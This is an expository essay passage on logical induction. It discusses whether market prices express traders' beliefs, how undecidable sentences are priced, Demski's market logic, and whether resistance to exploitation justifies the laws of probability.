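Svozil's price path is tailored to one trader, and he points out that no single price move makes both a permanent holder and a permanent short seller lose. MarketMaker offers both kinds of trader the same prices. It lets them win money from each other, and the budgets ensure that no trader can lose to the others forever. A trader who ran the whole algorithm ahead of time could learn tomorrow's prices, as Svozil's second trader does, but traders limited to polynomial time can't do that.

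### Traders without opinions

In the example with the 70-cent price, the first trader seems to think that A is 80% likely, since she buys below 80 cents and sells above it. The second seems to think it is 50% likely. The price is then a weighted average of their opinions, (2 × 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.7. The first trader's opinion counts double because she trades twice as much for each cent of difference between the price and her estimate.

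However, a trader is only a rule that turns prices into orders. It needs no beliefs, and it has no utility function, which is a measure of how much someone values each outcome. The first trader's rule could equally describe someone who has no view about A but expects to resell it for 80 cents tomorrow.

Some traders cannot have an opinion about the sentences they trade. Suppose one trader orders 0.8 − x shares of A at price x, and the only other trader in A or "not not A" is the earlier one that buys the cheaper of the two and sells the more expensive. Both sentences then settle at 80 cents. The second trader is the only one that trades "not not A", and it would also have placed no orders if both prices were 30 cents, so the price of "not not A" is not an average of anyone's opinions about that sentence.

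In other methods that combine the advice of many experts, including those inspired by Solomonoff, each expert makes predictions and a master algorithm gives more weight to the accurate ones. A trader in a logical inductor sees the combined prediction and only has to find a flaw in it. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a key difference.

### Do ordinary markets average opinions?

People who bet in real prediction markets usually do have opinions, but the price can differ from their average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) analyses a market with two contracts, one that pays $1 if an event happens and one that pays $1 if it does not. The traders have fixed budgets and care only about their expected winnings. Traders who think the event is even slightly more likely than the first contract's price spend their whole budgets on that contract, and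 those who think it less likely spend theirs on the other. Manski shows that the first contract's price then equals the share of the money held by traders whose belief is above that price.

At a price of 70 cents, for example, 70% of the money belongs to people who think the event more than 70% likely. The mean belief, weighted by money, can lie anywhere between 49% and 91%. It is near 49% if these people put the probability barely above 70% and the others are sure the event won't happen. It is near 91% if these people are certain it will happen and the others put the probability barely below 70%. In general, a price of p puts the mean between p² and 2p − p². The range is much narrower at a price of 95 cents, where the mean must be between about 90% and 99.8%.

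The economics blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) called an early version of Manski's paper "something of a red herring". Supporters of prediction markets claim that the price is a good predictor of the event, and Manski had not shown that any other way of combining the traders' information predicts better. This defence also applies to logical induction, because the calibration theorem compares prices with truth values and so holds whether or not the prices are an average of anything.

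Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) show in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that the price equals the traders' mean belief if they have logarithmic utility, so that each extra dollar matters less the richer they are. A trader with wealth w and belief q then buys w(q − p) ÷ (p(1 − p)) shares at price p. Her order is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price, so buy and sell orders balance when the price equals the mean belief. If richer traders tend to hold different views from poorer ones, this mean is weighted by wealth.

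For most other standard forms of risk aversion, the price stays within about a percentage point of the mean belief when the traders' beliefs span ten points. Manski's assumptions produce the largest gaps of any case Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider. They also look at the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Under every combination of assumptions they tried, the mean belief that fitted both figures was close to 55%.

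He and Treich (2012), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy*, prove that if all traders have the same wealth and the same utility function, only logarithmic utility makes the price equal their mean belief for every possible spread of beliefs. The traders must also have no other stake in the event. Suppose that traders with logarithmic utility each have $1, will each receive another $1 if the event happens, and all think it 60% likely. Since they will be poorer if it doesn't happen, they want to bet against it as insurance. He and Treich's formula then gives a price of about 43 cents rather than 60.

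He and Treich also give an example with more than one possible price. Two traders have a certain quadratic utility function, and one believes an event is 10% likely while the other believes it is 90% likely. Their orders cancel at about 24 cents, at 50 cents and at about 76 cents. Both traders' orders depend continuously on the price, so a logical inductor could include traders that follow the same rules. If nobody else traded the sentence, all three prices would be fixed points, and MarketMaker would accept whichever one its search found first. The order in which the algorithm lists fractions could then determine whether the price is 24, 50 or 76 cents.

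### When wealth works like probability

In one kind of market, the price is an average of the traders' beliefs and changes with evidence as a Bayesian reasoner's probability would. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who follow the Kelly criterion, which sets stakes to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. This is equivalent to maximizing expected logarithmic utility. A trader who assigns the event probability q stakes (q − p) ÷ (1 − p) of her wealth on it if q is above the price p, and (p − q) ÷ p of her wealth against it if q is below p.

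Suppose two Kelly bettors have $60 each, and one thinks an event 80% likely while the other thinks it 40% likely. The price is the average of their beliefs, 60 cents.

| | Bettor who believes 80% | Bettor who believes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | half her wealth, $30, on the event | a third of her wealth, $20, against it |
| Shares bought | 50 at 60 cents | 50 at 40 cents |
| Wealth if the event happens | $80 | $40 |
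| Wealth if it does not | $30 | $90 |

If the event happens, the first bettor has 2/3 of the money and the second has 1/3. A Bayesian would reach the same fractions by treating the two beliefs as hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 1/2. Under the first hypothesis, the event had a probability of 0.8, so the new probability of that hypothesis is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3. If the event does not happen, both methods give 1/4 and 3/4. If the bettors keep the same beliefs and bet on another event of the same kind, the price is about 67 cents if the first event happened and 50 cents if it did not.

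Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth, each with a fixed, randomly chosen belief about the probability of an event. After 15 rounds, in which the event happened 10 times, the distribution of money among the bettors almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior and seen the same results. The market learned because money moved from the less accurate bettors to the more accurate ones.

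They also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. In each round, a forecaster's penalty is ln(1/p), where p is the probability she gave to what happened. The market's total penalty exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the best bettor's initial share of the money. If that share is half, the difference is at most ln 2, about 0.69, however many rounds there are.

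Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as an extension of this idea to all the sentences of a formal language. The weights 2<sup>−k−b</sup> resemble the bettors' starting wealth, since both determine how much influence each trader has before any results are known. But a Kelly bettor stakes a fraction of her wealth, so each success automatically increases her influence. A successful trader in a logical inductor can sustain larger losses than before, but it affects prices more only if its rule places larger orders. The Kelly bettors also learn the result of each bet before the next one, whereas a trader may have to wait a very long time for a proof. The result about Bayesian weights therefore doesn't apply to logical inductors.

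### Who is the believer?

If the traders need not believe anything, perhaps the prices express the market maker's beliefs. She has to buy and sell at the posted prices, and in the tradition of de Finetti, the price at which someone would both buy and sell a share measures her degree of belief. Garrabrant and colleagues describe traders as buying shares from the reasoner and selling shares to her.

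This fits the imagined market maker better than it fits the subroutine. MarketMaker never receives the list of theorems, and it sets prices only to stop one trader from gaining. If that trader always sold "1+1=2", MarketMaker would set that sentence's price to zero, even after the deductive process had published the sentence. Similarly, if a human bookmaker sets odds only to balance her books, they depend on what her customers want to bet and may differ from what she thinks.

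The prices are better read as the beliefs of the whole algorithm. It takes in theorems through Budgeter, picks up patterns through the traders, and produces a single list of numbers that becomes coherent in the limit. The results about provability and calibration describe that list, not any individual part of the algorithm. Beygelzimer and colleagues similarly attribute the Bayesian updating in their simulation to the market's "composite agent", since no single bettor updates.

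A market's prices do not always reflect what its traders know between them. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave language models separate clues that together settled a question, and in the hardest version the median market priced the right answer at only 50 cents. Theorems about logical inductors rule out some failures of this kind, but only over infinite sequences of sentences. The price the algorithm gives a sentence on any given day may depend on the order in which it tries fractions. That makes the price partly arbitrary, though a mathematician's first guess about an unfamiliar conjecture may be too.

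The prices may also express nobody's beliefs. The definition of a logical inductor includes prices, traders and a deductive process, but no believer, and it applies however the prices were produced. A printed tide table can accurately list the times of high water without believing anything, and a list of prices could be equally reliable about arithmetic.

The case for attributing the beliefs to the whole algorithm is strongest when someone uses it to form her own opinions, as the reasoner who fills in the spreadsheet does. She runs all three subroutines, and she has reason to rely on the results because she can prove theorems about them. If she writes 0.7 beside A in the example with two traders, the belief is hers, even though one trader stops buying at 80 cents and the other at 50.

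## What is the price of a sentence that is never settled?

Some sentences never appear on the deductive process's lists, and neither do their negations. Logicians call a sentence undecidable in a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, assuming that the axioms are true of the natural numbers.

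Shares in sentences that are never settled are awkward for the market reading. If the market maker pays $1 for a share when its sentence is published, she never pays for a share in the consistency of Peano arithmetic, and no refutation ever makes that share worthless. Its owner can sell it, but the buyer is then in the same position, so it is unclear what anyone is paying for.

### Value without a payout

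Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the picture of a market maker who pays out when a sentence is proved is "illustrative but incomplete". They define exploitation by the value of a trader's holdings in every plausible world, not by payments. On every day, an undecidable sentence is true in some plausible worlds and false in others.

*Logical Induction* gives the example of two sentences, A and B, where Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. It cannot refute either one, because a refutation of A, together with "A or B", would prove B, and vice versa. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten shares of B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5.

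| World | Ten shares of A | Ten shares of B | Cash | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only A true | $10 | $0 | −$5 | $5 |
| only B true | $0 | $10 | −$5 | $5 |
| both true | $10 | $10 | −$5 | $15 |
| neither true (plausible only until "A or B" is published) | $0 | $0 | −$5 | −$5 |

Once the process publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. The trader is at least $5 ahead, although nobody will ever prove which of her shares are worth $1. If the prices stayed the same and she made the same purchase every day, she would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the prices of A and B must therefore add up to at least $1 in the limit. When they reach $1, she can sell her twenty shares for $10 and take her profit in cash.

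### Truth and provability

A market could pay only on proof, but its prices would then mean something else. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out, it would be a prediction market for whether the theory proves each sentence. Suppose that a reasoner thinks there is a 50% chance that the theory proves A, a 30% chance that it refutes A, and a 20% chance that it does neither. Ignoring the cost of waiting, she would value the shares like this:

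| Shares | If they pay only on proof | If they are valued by truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 cents | between 50 and 70 cents |
| "not A" | 30 cents | between 30 and 50 cents |
| one of each | 80 cents | $1 |

In the proof-paying market, a share of A and a share of "not A" are together worth 80 cents because the theory has an 80% chance of settling A. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so a market that values shares by truth has to divide the other 20 cents between them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that this use of plausible worlds makes the two prices add up to $1, though in a logical inductor the sum is exactly $1 only in the limit.

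Betting against A also works differently in the two markets. If shares pay only on proof, someone who sells A for 50 cents keeps the money if the theory refutes A or never settles it, while someone who buys "not A" gets paid only if the theory refutes A. If plausible worlds determine a share's value, selling A at 50 cents and buying "not A" at 50 cents produce the same gain or loss in every world.

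Paying on proof makes sense for a market that offers rewards for solving open problems. *Logical Share Splitting*, an online post, describes a sponsor who wants A proved or disproved and issues shares in both A and "not A". Its basic rule lets a trader exchange a share of A and a share of B for a share of "A and B" and a share of "A or B". If B is "not A", the trader gets a contradiction worth nothing and a tautology worth $1. If the sponsor sells the pair for 90 cents, anyone can make 10 cents without doing any mathematics.

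The post solves this by switching to intuitionistic logic, which does not assume the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or false. In intuitionistic logic, proving "A or B" requires proving A or proving B, so traders can't redeem the pair until somebody proves or disproves A. The two prices add up to at most $1, and to $0 if the traders know that A is undecidable. In the comments, a reader defended the classical sum of $1 because the price of A can then be read as the probability that A is true. That is useful to a reasoner who wants to know how confident to be in A, but the sponsor wants to pay for proofs.

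Another commenter suggested keeping classical logic but issuing shares in "A is provable" and "not A is provable". Logic does not guarantee that either is true, so a trader who holds both shares cannot automatically cash them in. In a logical inductor, though, the price of "Peano arithmetic proves A" does not behave like the price of a share that pays on proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if Peano arithmetic could prove that it does not prove A, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Peano arithmetic therefore never refutes "Peano arithmetic proves A", even when A is "1+1=3", and the price of a sentence that the theory never refutes cannot tend to zero.

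### How low the price can go

A's limit price is above $0 if the theory doesn't refute A, and below $1 if the theory doesn't prove A. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result non-dogmatism.

The trader who enforces the lower bound starts with $1. She buys one share of A when its price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25, a third when it falls below 12.5, and so on. After ten purchases she has spent less than $1 and owns ten shares, which are worth $10 in any world where A is true. If the theory never refutes A, there is always a plausible world where A is true. So if the price tended to zero, she would accumulate shares without limit and exploit the market. The full proof makes her purchases gradual. The same strategy applied to "not A" keeps the price of A from tending to $1.

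The result is related to Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths, because someone who revises her beliefs by Bayes' theorem can never move away from either number. Extended to logical uncertainty, the rule would forbid 0 and 1 for every sentence that nobody has proved or refuted. A logical inductor's belief state breaks this extended rule every day. But its prices can move away from 0 and 1, and non-dogmatism ensures that the price of an undecidable sentence doesn't stay at either.

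A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a stronger guarantee. Suppose the deductive process starts with pure logic and a symbol "∈" that has no assigned meaning. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are an infinite list of rules for using "∈" to mean "is a member of". If each axiom had an independent 50% chance of being true, the first n would all be true with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and the whole theory would have probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this can't happen. If a program can produce a list of sentences, and the list is consistent with what the deductive process proves, then the limit prices of all the sentences stay above a single positive number. Let the nth sentence be "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true". Then set theory as a whole has a positive probability, assuming ZFC is consistent.

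For individual sentences, the Occam bounds specify how the minimum depends on complexity. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs A, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. There is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that

P<sub>∞</sub>(A) ≥ C × 2<sup>−κ(A)</sup> if the theory does not refute A, and

P<sub>∞</sub>(A) ≤ 1 − C × 2<sup>−κ(A)</sup> if the theory does not prove A.

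A sentence whose shortest program is 20 bits longer therefore has a minimum price about a million times lower.

The powers of 2 come from an argument about a trader who divides $1 among all programs, giving each program of length k a budget of 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars. These budgets add up to at most $1 because no program is the beginning of another. She uses each program's budget to buy shares of the sentence it outputs, but only when the price is far below the budget, and she saves part of the budget in case the price falls further. If there were no constant C, she could find unrefuted sentences priced at a thousandth of their budgets, a millionth, and so on. She could then buy more and more shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world, while spending at most $1 in total.

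The bounds prevent extreme confidence but give little guidance about the price. No program can compute κ(A) in general, and the theorem does not give a value for C.

### What the credence is about

A completion of a theory is a consistent extension of it that settles every sentence. Each consistent world describes one completion. If we read prices as credences, a limit price of 40 cents for an undecidable sentence therefore means that the completions in which it is true have a total weight of 40%.

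The meaning of this weight depends on one's philosophy of mathematics. ZFC does not decide the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is nevertheless either true or false can treat the weight as her confidence that it is true. If she instead thinks there is no such fact, because set theory can legitimately be extended with either the hypothesis or its negation, the weight only records how much the market favours each kind of extension.

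In arithmetic, most people think that only one completion is true, the one that describes the actual natural numbers. A logical inductor need not concentrate its weight there. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, it must be true, because if some even number were not the sum of two primes, Peano arithmetic could prove this by checking the smaller primes. But by non-dogmatism, the conjecture's limit price would be below $1, because some completions include the statement that a counterexample exists. The price would stay below $1 in the limit even though the process would eventually publish a proof for every even number. Peano arithmetic can't prove that the conjecture is undecidable, since that would prove its own consistency, so the process would never publish the fact from which an outside observer could conclude that the conjecture is true.

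There is also no evidence of how accurate these prices are. The calibration theorem covers only sentences that the theory eventually settles, so a market's record on those sentences does not directly test its price for an undecidable one. That price must fit with the prices of other sentences and respect the Occam bounds, but these requirements usually leave a wide range of possible values.

Some undecidable sentences are about matters outside mathematics. If the language contains atomic sentences b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub> and so on that do not appear in the theory's axioms, b<sub>n</sub> can stand for "the nth coin toss lands heads". No proof will settle that sentence, but looking at the coin will, so a credence in it is an ordinary forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit prices give every finite sequence of results at least some fixed fraction of the probability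 that Solomonoff's method of prediction gives it. That method favours sequences that short programs can produce.

### Betting on a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object to how much logical induction depends on a chosen theory. Logical induction cannot explain why anyone should trust Peano arithmetic. They would like the explanation to be that trusting formal theories makes money, and they propose a market that settles bets without a theory.

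A payout is easy to define for some claims. "Bob will die" is verifiable, meaning that if it is true, someone will eventually find out, so a share in it can pay $1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, so a share in it can pay $1 immediately, on condition that the owner returns the dollar if Bob dies. But "somebody is immortal" is neither verifiable nor falsifiable, since no single death refutes it and no amount of survival proves it.

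Checking such claims on larger and larger finite samples can give the wrong answer. The sentence "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but if on day t we consider only the numbers up to t, it passes the check every day, because t is the largest of them.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule can give every sentence of arithmetic a value that tends to $1 if the sentence is true and to $0 if it is false. The claim that a sentence's value tends to $1 has the same fairly simple logical form however complicated the sentence is. If such a rule existed, that form could be used to define truth for all arithmetical sentences within arithmetic itself, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Logical inductors' prices are computable and converge, so by the same argument their limits cannot match arithmetical truth for every sentence.

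The alternative is to bet on a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, adapted from Hintikka's work on the meaning of "some" and "every". The Verifier chooses a finite set of numbers to try when a sentence begins with "for some number", and the Falsifier chooses when it begins with "for every number". After they replace all the "some" and "every" phrases with particular numbers, a calculation determines the winner, who gets $1. Buying a share in the sentence means playing as the Verifier.

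In the game for "for every number, there is a larger prime", if the Falsifier chooses 1,000,000, the Verifier can win with 1,000,003. A simple program can always find a winning answer by searching for the next prime. In the game for "some number is at least as large as every number", the Verifier moves first, and whatever numbers she chooses, the Falsifier wins by adding 1 to the largest.

The traders in this market are programs with limited budgets that also play the games. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that every price converges. The price tends to $1 if some program can win as the Verifier against every opposing program, and to $0 if some program can always win as the Falsifier.

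This leaves out many true sentences, because a winning strategy can exist even if no program can follow it. One such sentence is "for every program there is a number t such that, if the program ever halts, it halts within t steps". The Falsifier names a program, the Verifier chooses t, and the Falsifier then tries to name a later step at which the program halts. If a program always won as the Verifier, we could use it to determine which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible. No program can always win as the Falsifier either, since a correct t exists for whatever program it names, and some opponent has that t written into its code. The theorem therefore does not determine the limit price of this sentence. Peano arithmetic proves the sentence easily, so in a logical inductor its price tends to $1.

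Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this gap and two further limitations. First, the limit prices in their market do not form an ordinary probability distribution. In ordinary probability theory, the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that some number up to 10 has it, up to 100, and so on. Their prices cannot always satisfy this rule, although they criticize logical induction for the same failure. Second, in a real market, one side's strategy may cost more to run than the other's, and the price would then reflect that cost as well as the chance of winning.

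### Is classical logic built into the market?

In 2012, before logical induction, Abram Demski published a computable method for assigning probabilities that are coherent in the limit. In *Market Logic I*, he argues that logical induction's prices approach classical probabilities only because the framework builds classical logic into the plausible worlds. He concludes that logical induction offers "no normative evidence" for classical logic or classical probability theory.

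The assumption is easier to see in an early draft of the theory that Demski describes, where the market maker bought back a share of A together with a share of "not A" for $1. A trader who found the pair on sale for 95 cents could exchange it for $1 at once. So under the market maker's own rule, traders profited from trades that pushed the two prices towards a total of $1.

Demski reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, in which the prices of A and "not A" don't have to add up to $1. Conditioning on "A or not A" restores the classical probabilities. If A cost 30 cents, "not A" 50 cents and "A or not A" 80 cents, dividing the first two prices by the third would give probabilities of 37.5% and 62.5%. Eisenstat's version is unpublished, so the only evidence for these properties is Demski's short description.

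Demski then asks which logic a market would produce if nobody imposed one. His goods can be anything with a price between $0 and $1, and they never have to turn out true or false. In *Market Logic II*, he builds logical operations out of contracts. To bet against a good G, a trader must set aside $1 as security, so "not G" is worth $1 minus the price of G. A contract for "G or H" pays whichever is worth more, and a contract for "G and H" pays whichever is worth less.

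If G costs 30 cents, "not G" is worth 70. "G or not G" is also worth 70 cents, although it would be worth $1 in classical logic, and the contradiction "G and not G" is worth 30 cents instead of nothing. Demski also defines a second kind of "or" that adds the two prices, with a maximum of $1, so "G or not G" is worth $1. The result resembles the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, in which sentences can have truth values between 0 and 1. It isn't intuitionistic, because betting against "not G" always gives back G.

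This market defines "not G" as $1 minus G, so their prices add up to $1 by definition. It therefore cannot test that law, which Demski says the original framework assumed. In a market that pays only on proof, betting against A differs from betting on "not A", but this definition would treat them as the same bet. Demski acknowledges that limiting prices to between $0 and $1 is also an assumption, and he presents the posts as a hurried sketch without a complete construction.

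Demski's objection to the original framework is still correct for undecidable sentences. In *Market Logic II*, he points out that a Dutch book can force the prices of a sentence and its negation to add up to $1 only if the bet is certain to be resolved. If the theory settles A, the bet is resolved, because the process eventually publishes A or "not A", and a pair of shares, one in each, pays $1 even in a market that pays only on proof. If A is undecidable, the pair is worth $1 only because the framework values shares in classical worlds, and someone who rejects excluded middle has no reason to accept that choice. Demski concedes that his argument may not persuade someone who already thinks that every meaningful statement is true or false.

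Garrabrant and colleagues take classical logic as given and ask how a reasoner with limited computing power should apply it. Some of their results, such as the convergence of each price, don't depend on classical logic.

In a later post, *Market Truth*, Demski brings classical logic back by adding a trader with infinite wealth, who enforces it and the theorems of Peano arithmetic on the goods that represent arithmetical sentences. No other trader can afford to move those prices, so the designer is again building classical logic in. Demski also considers defining truth as a market's limiting price, but doubts the idea because rational deliberation could still end in a mistake. Goldbach's conjecture supports his doubt for logical inductors, because if it is undecidable, it is true but its limiting price is below $1.

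## Does resistance to exploitation make beliefs rational?

Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weaker form of the older demand that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against a reasoner at her own prices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this demand to support the laws of probability in works published in 1931 and 1937. Vineberg (2016) notes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, and that philosophers still disagree about what he meant to prove.

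### The classical argument

A modern version of the argument has four steps:

1. Someone with credence p in a sentence should be willing to pay anything below p dollars for a share in it, and to sell a share for anything above p dollars.
2. If her credences break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses her money in every possible world.
3. It is irrational to accept a set of bets if refusing them all would leave her better off in every possible world.
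4. Credences that require irrational choices are themselves irrational.

Suppose she has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. She will pay almost $1.20 for a share in each, and the two shares together pay exactly $1 whether or not it rains, so she is sure to lose almost $0.20. The second step of the argument is one half of the theorem about sure gains proved earlier. The argument also needs the other half, that credences obeying the laws of probability can't lead to a sure loss, because otherwise everyone would count as irrational.

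In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) points out that steps 2 and 3 depend on which worlds count as possible. The argument supports all the laws of probability only if every possible world obeys logic, and that assumption introduces logical omniscience.

Suppose a bookmaker has computed the 87,653rd digit of π and the reasoner has not. She gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. If the digit is not a 7, he can sell her a share in "it is a 7" for 9 cents. The share is worthless in every consistent world, so this single bet is a Dutch book. A bookmaker who had peeked at a coin could also take her money, but that would not be a Dutch book, because she would win the same bet in some possible world. If being open to a Dutch book makes a person irrational, then every human being is irrational, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that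 the person does not. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this point about the bookmaker's knowledge to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who made it in 1990.

### Hacking's weaker version

Ian Hacking's solution in 1967 was to count more worlds as possible. A world is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by experience, reasoning or any other mental activity. Hacking required only that she avoid bets that lose in every personally possible world.

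Pettigrew defends this by describing rationality as doing the best one can with limited resources and a limited point of view. Someone who doesn't know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man might bet that Ella Baker mentored one of them but not the other. She is certain to lose, but she has no way of seeing this. Similarly, a logic student can reasonably doubt Peirce's law, "if p follows from 'if p then q', then p", until she has filled in the four rows of its truth table, even though it is a tautology.

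Hacking's version allows the reasoner to give 10% to each candidate for a digit of π. But it also allows her to give 91% to 7 and 1% to each of the others, because these credences add up to 100% and nothing she has worked out contradicts them. If she refuses to think about the problem, she never rules anything out, so she can keep these credences indefinitely without being open to criticism.

Pettigrew's answer to the second problem uses I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Someone who could easily check a proof before making an important bet is open to criticism if she doesn't. She can use this to decide when to think harder, but not what to believe about a digit she can't feasibly compute. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution. They call his methods "ultimately unsatisfactory", though close in spirit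 to their own.

### Fewer bettors and larger losses

Logical induction restricts who may bet and raises the amount that the bettor must win.

| | Classical argument | Hacking's version | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds used to value the bets | all consistent worlds | worlds the reasoner has not ruled out | worlds plausible on the day |
| Permitted bettors | anyone | anyone | traders that run in polynomial time |
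| What counts as a failure | one sure loss | one sure loss | unlimited gains by a trader with limited risk |
| Credence of 60% in Peirce's law | irrational | allowed until she checks it | allowed for finitely many days |

Peirce's law is true in every plausible world from the first day, because plausible worlds respect the connectives. A trader who buys it at 60 cents is therefore certain to make 40 cents. Hacking would excuse the student because she hasn't done the truth table, but she meets the logical induction criterion only if she eventually corrects the price.

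The new criterion also rules out the reasoner who favours sevens. Suppose she gives 91% to a 7 at each of the Ackermann positions in π, and sevens turn up there a tenth of the time. A trader sells shares in these sevens to her, one at a time, at 91 cents each. No single sale is a sure gain, so Hacking's version doesn't rule out her prices. But the trader is right nine times in ten and can limit the number of unsettled shares, so the trader's profits grow without bound.

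The criterion is stricter than the classical demand in one respect, because a trader can exploit a market by getting rich in only some of the plausible worlds, whereas a Dutch book must make money in every world. This limits how much of the criterion the classical argument can support.

The proofs that prices converge, that their limits are coherent, and that easily generated theorems get high prices early all use a trader whose wealth grows without limit in every plausible world. So on some day the reasoner would have been better off in every world still plausible if she had refused that trader's bets, and step 3 of the classical argument therefore applies to her.

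A sure-loss argument cannot show that a reasoner is irrational when her price for an undecidable sentence falls to zero. The trader who exploits her buys more and more shares for less than $1 in total. In worlds where the sentence is false, the reasoner keeps that money, so she would have been worse off refusing the bets. Non-dogmatism therefore needs a separate defence, such as Cromwell's rule.

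### Is the list of desiderata good evidence?

Garrabrant and colleagues rely mainly on a different argument. They had collected 17 desirable properties and designed their algorithm to satisfy only the first and the twelfth, but the ten in between turned out to follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion "captures a portion" of good reasoning, much as Bayesian probability gains support from the many good properties that follow from avoiding Dutch books.

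| | Property | Do logical inductors have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program can compute the probabilities | yes |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | in the limit |
| 3 | Approximate coherence before the limit | asymptotically |
| 4 | Matching the frequency of similar truths when nothing better is known | asymptotically |
| 5 | Calibration | asymptotically |
| 6 | No extreme beliefs without proof | in the limit |
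| 7 | Positive probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | in the limit |
| 8 | Predicting as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant | in the limit |
| 9 | Well-behaved conditional probabilities | asymptotically |
| 10 | Knowing what one believes | asymptotically |
| 11 | Trusting one's future beliefs over one's present ones | asymptotically |
| 12 | Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice | yes, in the sense of the criterion |
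| 13 | Growing certain of a universal claim as one sees all its instances | no |
| 14 | Efficiency | no |
| 15 | Directing thought to the questions that matter for a decision | no |
| 16 | Sensible answers about impossible situations | unclear |
| 17 | Using old evidence to support new theories | weakly |

"Asymptotically" means that the errors vanish along suitable infinite sequences of sentences, with no set date by which they become small. All ten bonus properties are either asymptotic in this sense or hold only in the limit. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its beliefs on finitely many days, so none of the ten constrains its beliefs on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well their algorithm achieves some of them.

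Garrabrant and colleagues did not invent most of the list, which helps their case. Leonard Savage asked for several of these properties in 1967, and Eells named others. But Garrabrant and colleagues chose the formal versions they proved, and those versions suit a theory about infinite sequences. The ten successes also have a common cause, since in each case some fast trader could profit repeatedly, forever, from a market that lacked the property. They are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent discoveries would be, though it is still informative that so many old demands amount to avoiding persistent, detectable errors.

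No computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit can have the thirteenth property, Gaifman's. The reason is similar to the argument by Mercier and colleagues described earlier. A machine that could determine whether any given program halts could calculate the reasoner's limit probabilities to any precision, by checking whether a search for a later day with a large enough change in probability would ever succeed. It could then use those probabilities to build a list of accepted sentences, as in the earlier argument.

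If the reasoner had Gaifman's property, the resulting list would contain every theorem and every true claim that all numbers pass some mechanical test. It would also settle every other question in arithmetic without contradiction. A version of Gödel's theorem for these stronger machines rules out such a list. Any rival theory with the first two properties must therefore also give up the thirteenth.

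This particular theory fails on efficiency and decision rationality. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs. There is also no way to make a logical inductor concentrate on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that allocates computing time and uses a partly trained inductor to identify facts related to the conjecture, but they call the idea purely speculative.

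The last two properties are harder to judge. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, we know that its negation implies every statement in classical logic, including 1=2. A logical inductor may give sensible conditional probabilities until the proof appears, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

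The problem of old evidence comes from cases like Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about its anomaly long before Einstein, yet it strongly supported general relativity once he had explained it. Logical inductors keep finding new patterns in old data, but only by trying every fast method of detecting patterns, which does little to explain how anyone thinks of a good theory.

### Belief without betting

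One can also accept all the theorems but deny that they are about belief. Step 1 of the classical argument ties credences to bets. The philosopher Alan Hájek introduces the argument the same way, matching a credence of 1/2 in heads with valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. But he and Lina Eriksson argued in 2007 that a degree of belief cannot consist in betting behaviour. They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences. He may be confident of rain, yet no bet on rain appeals to him because he doesn't care whether he wins.

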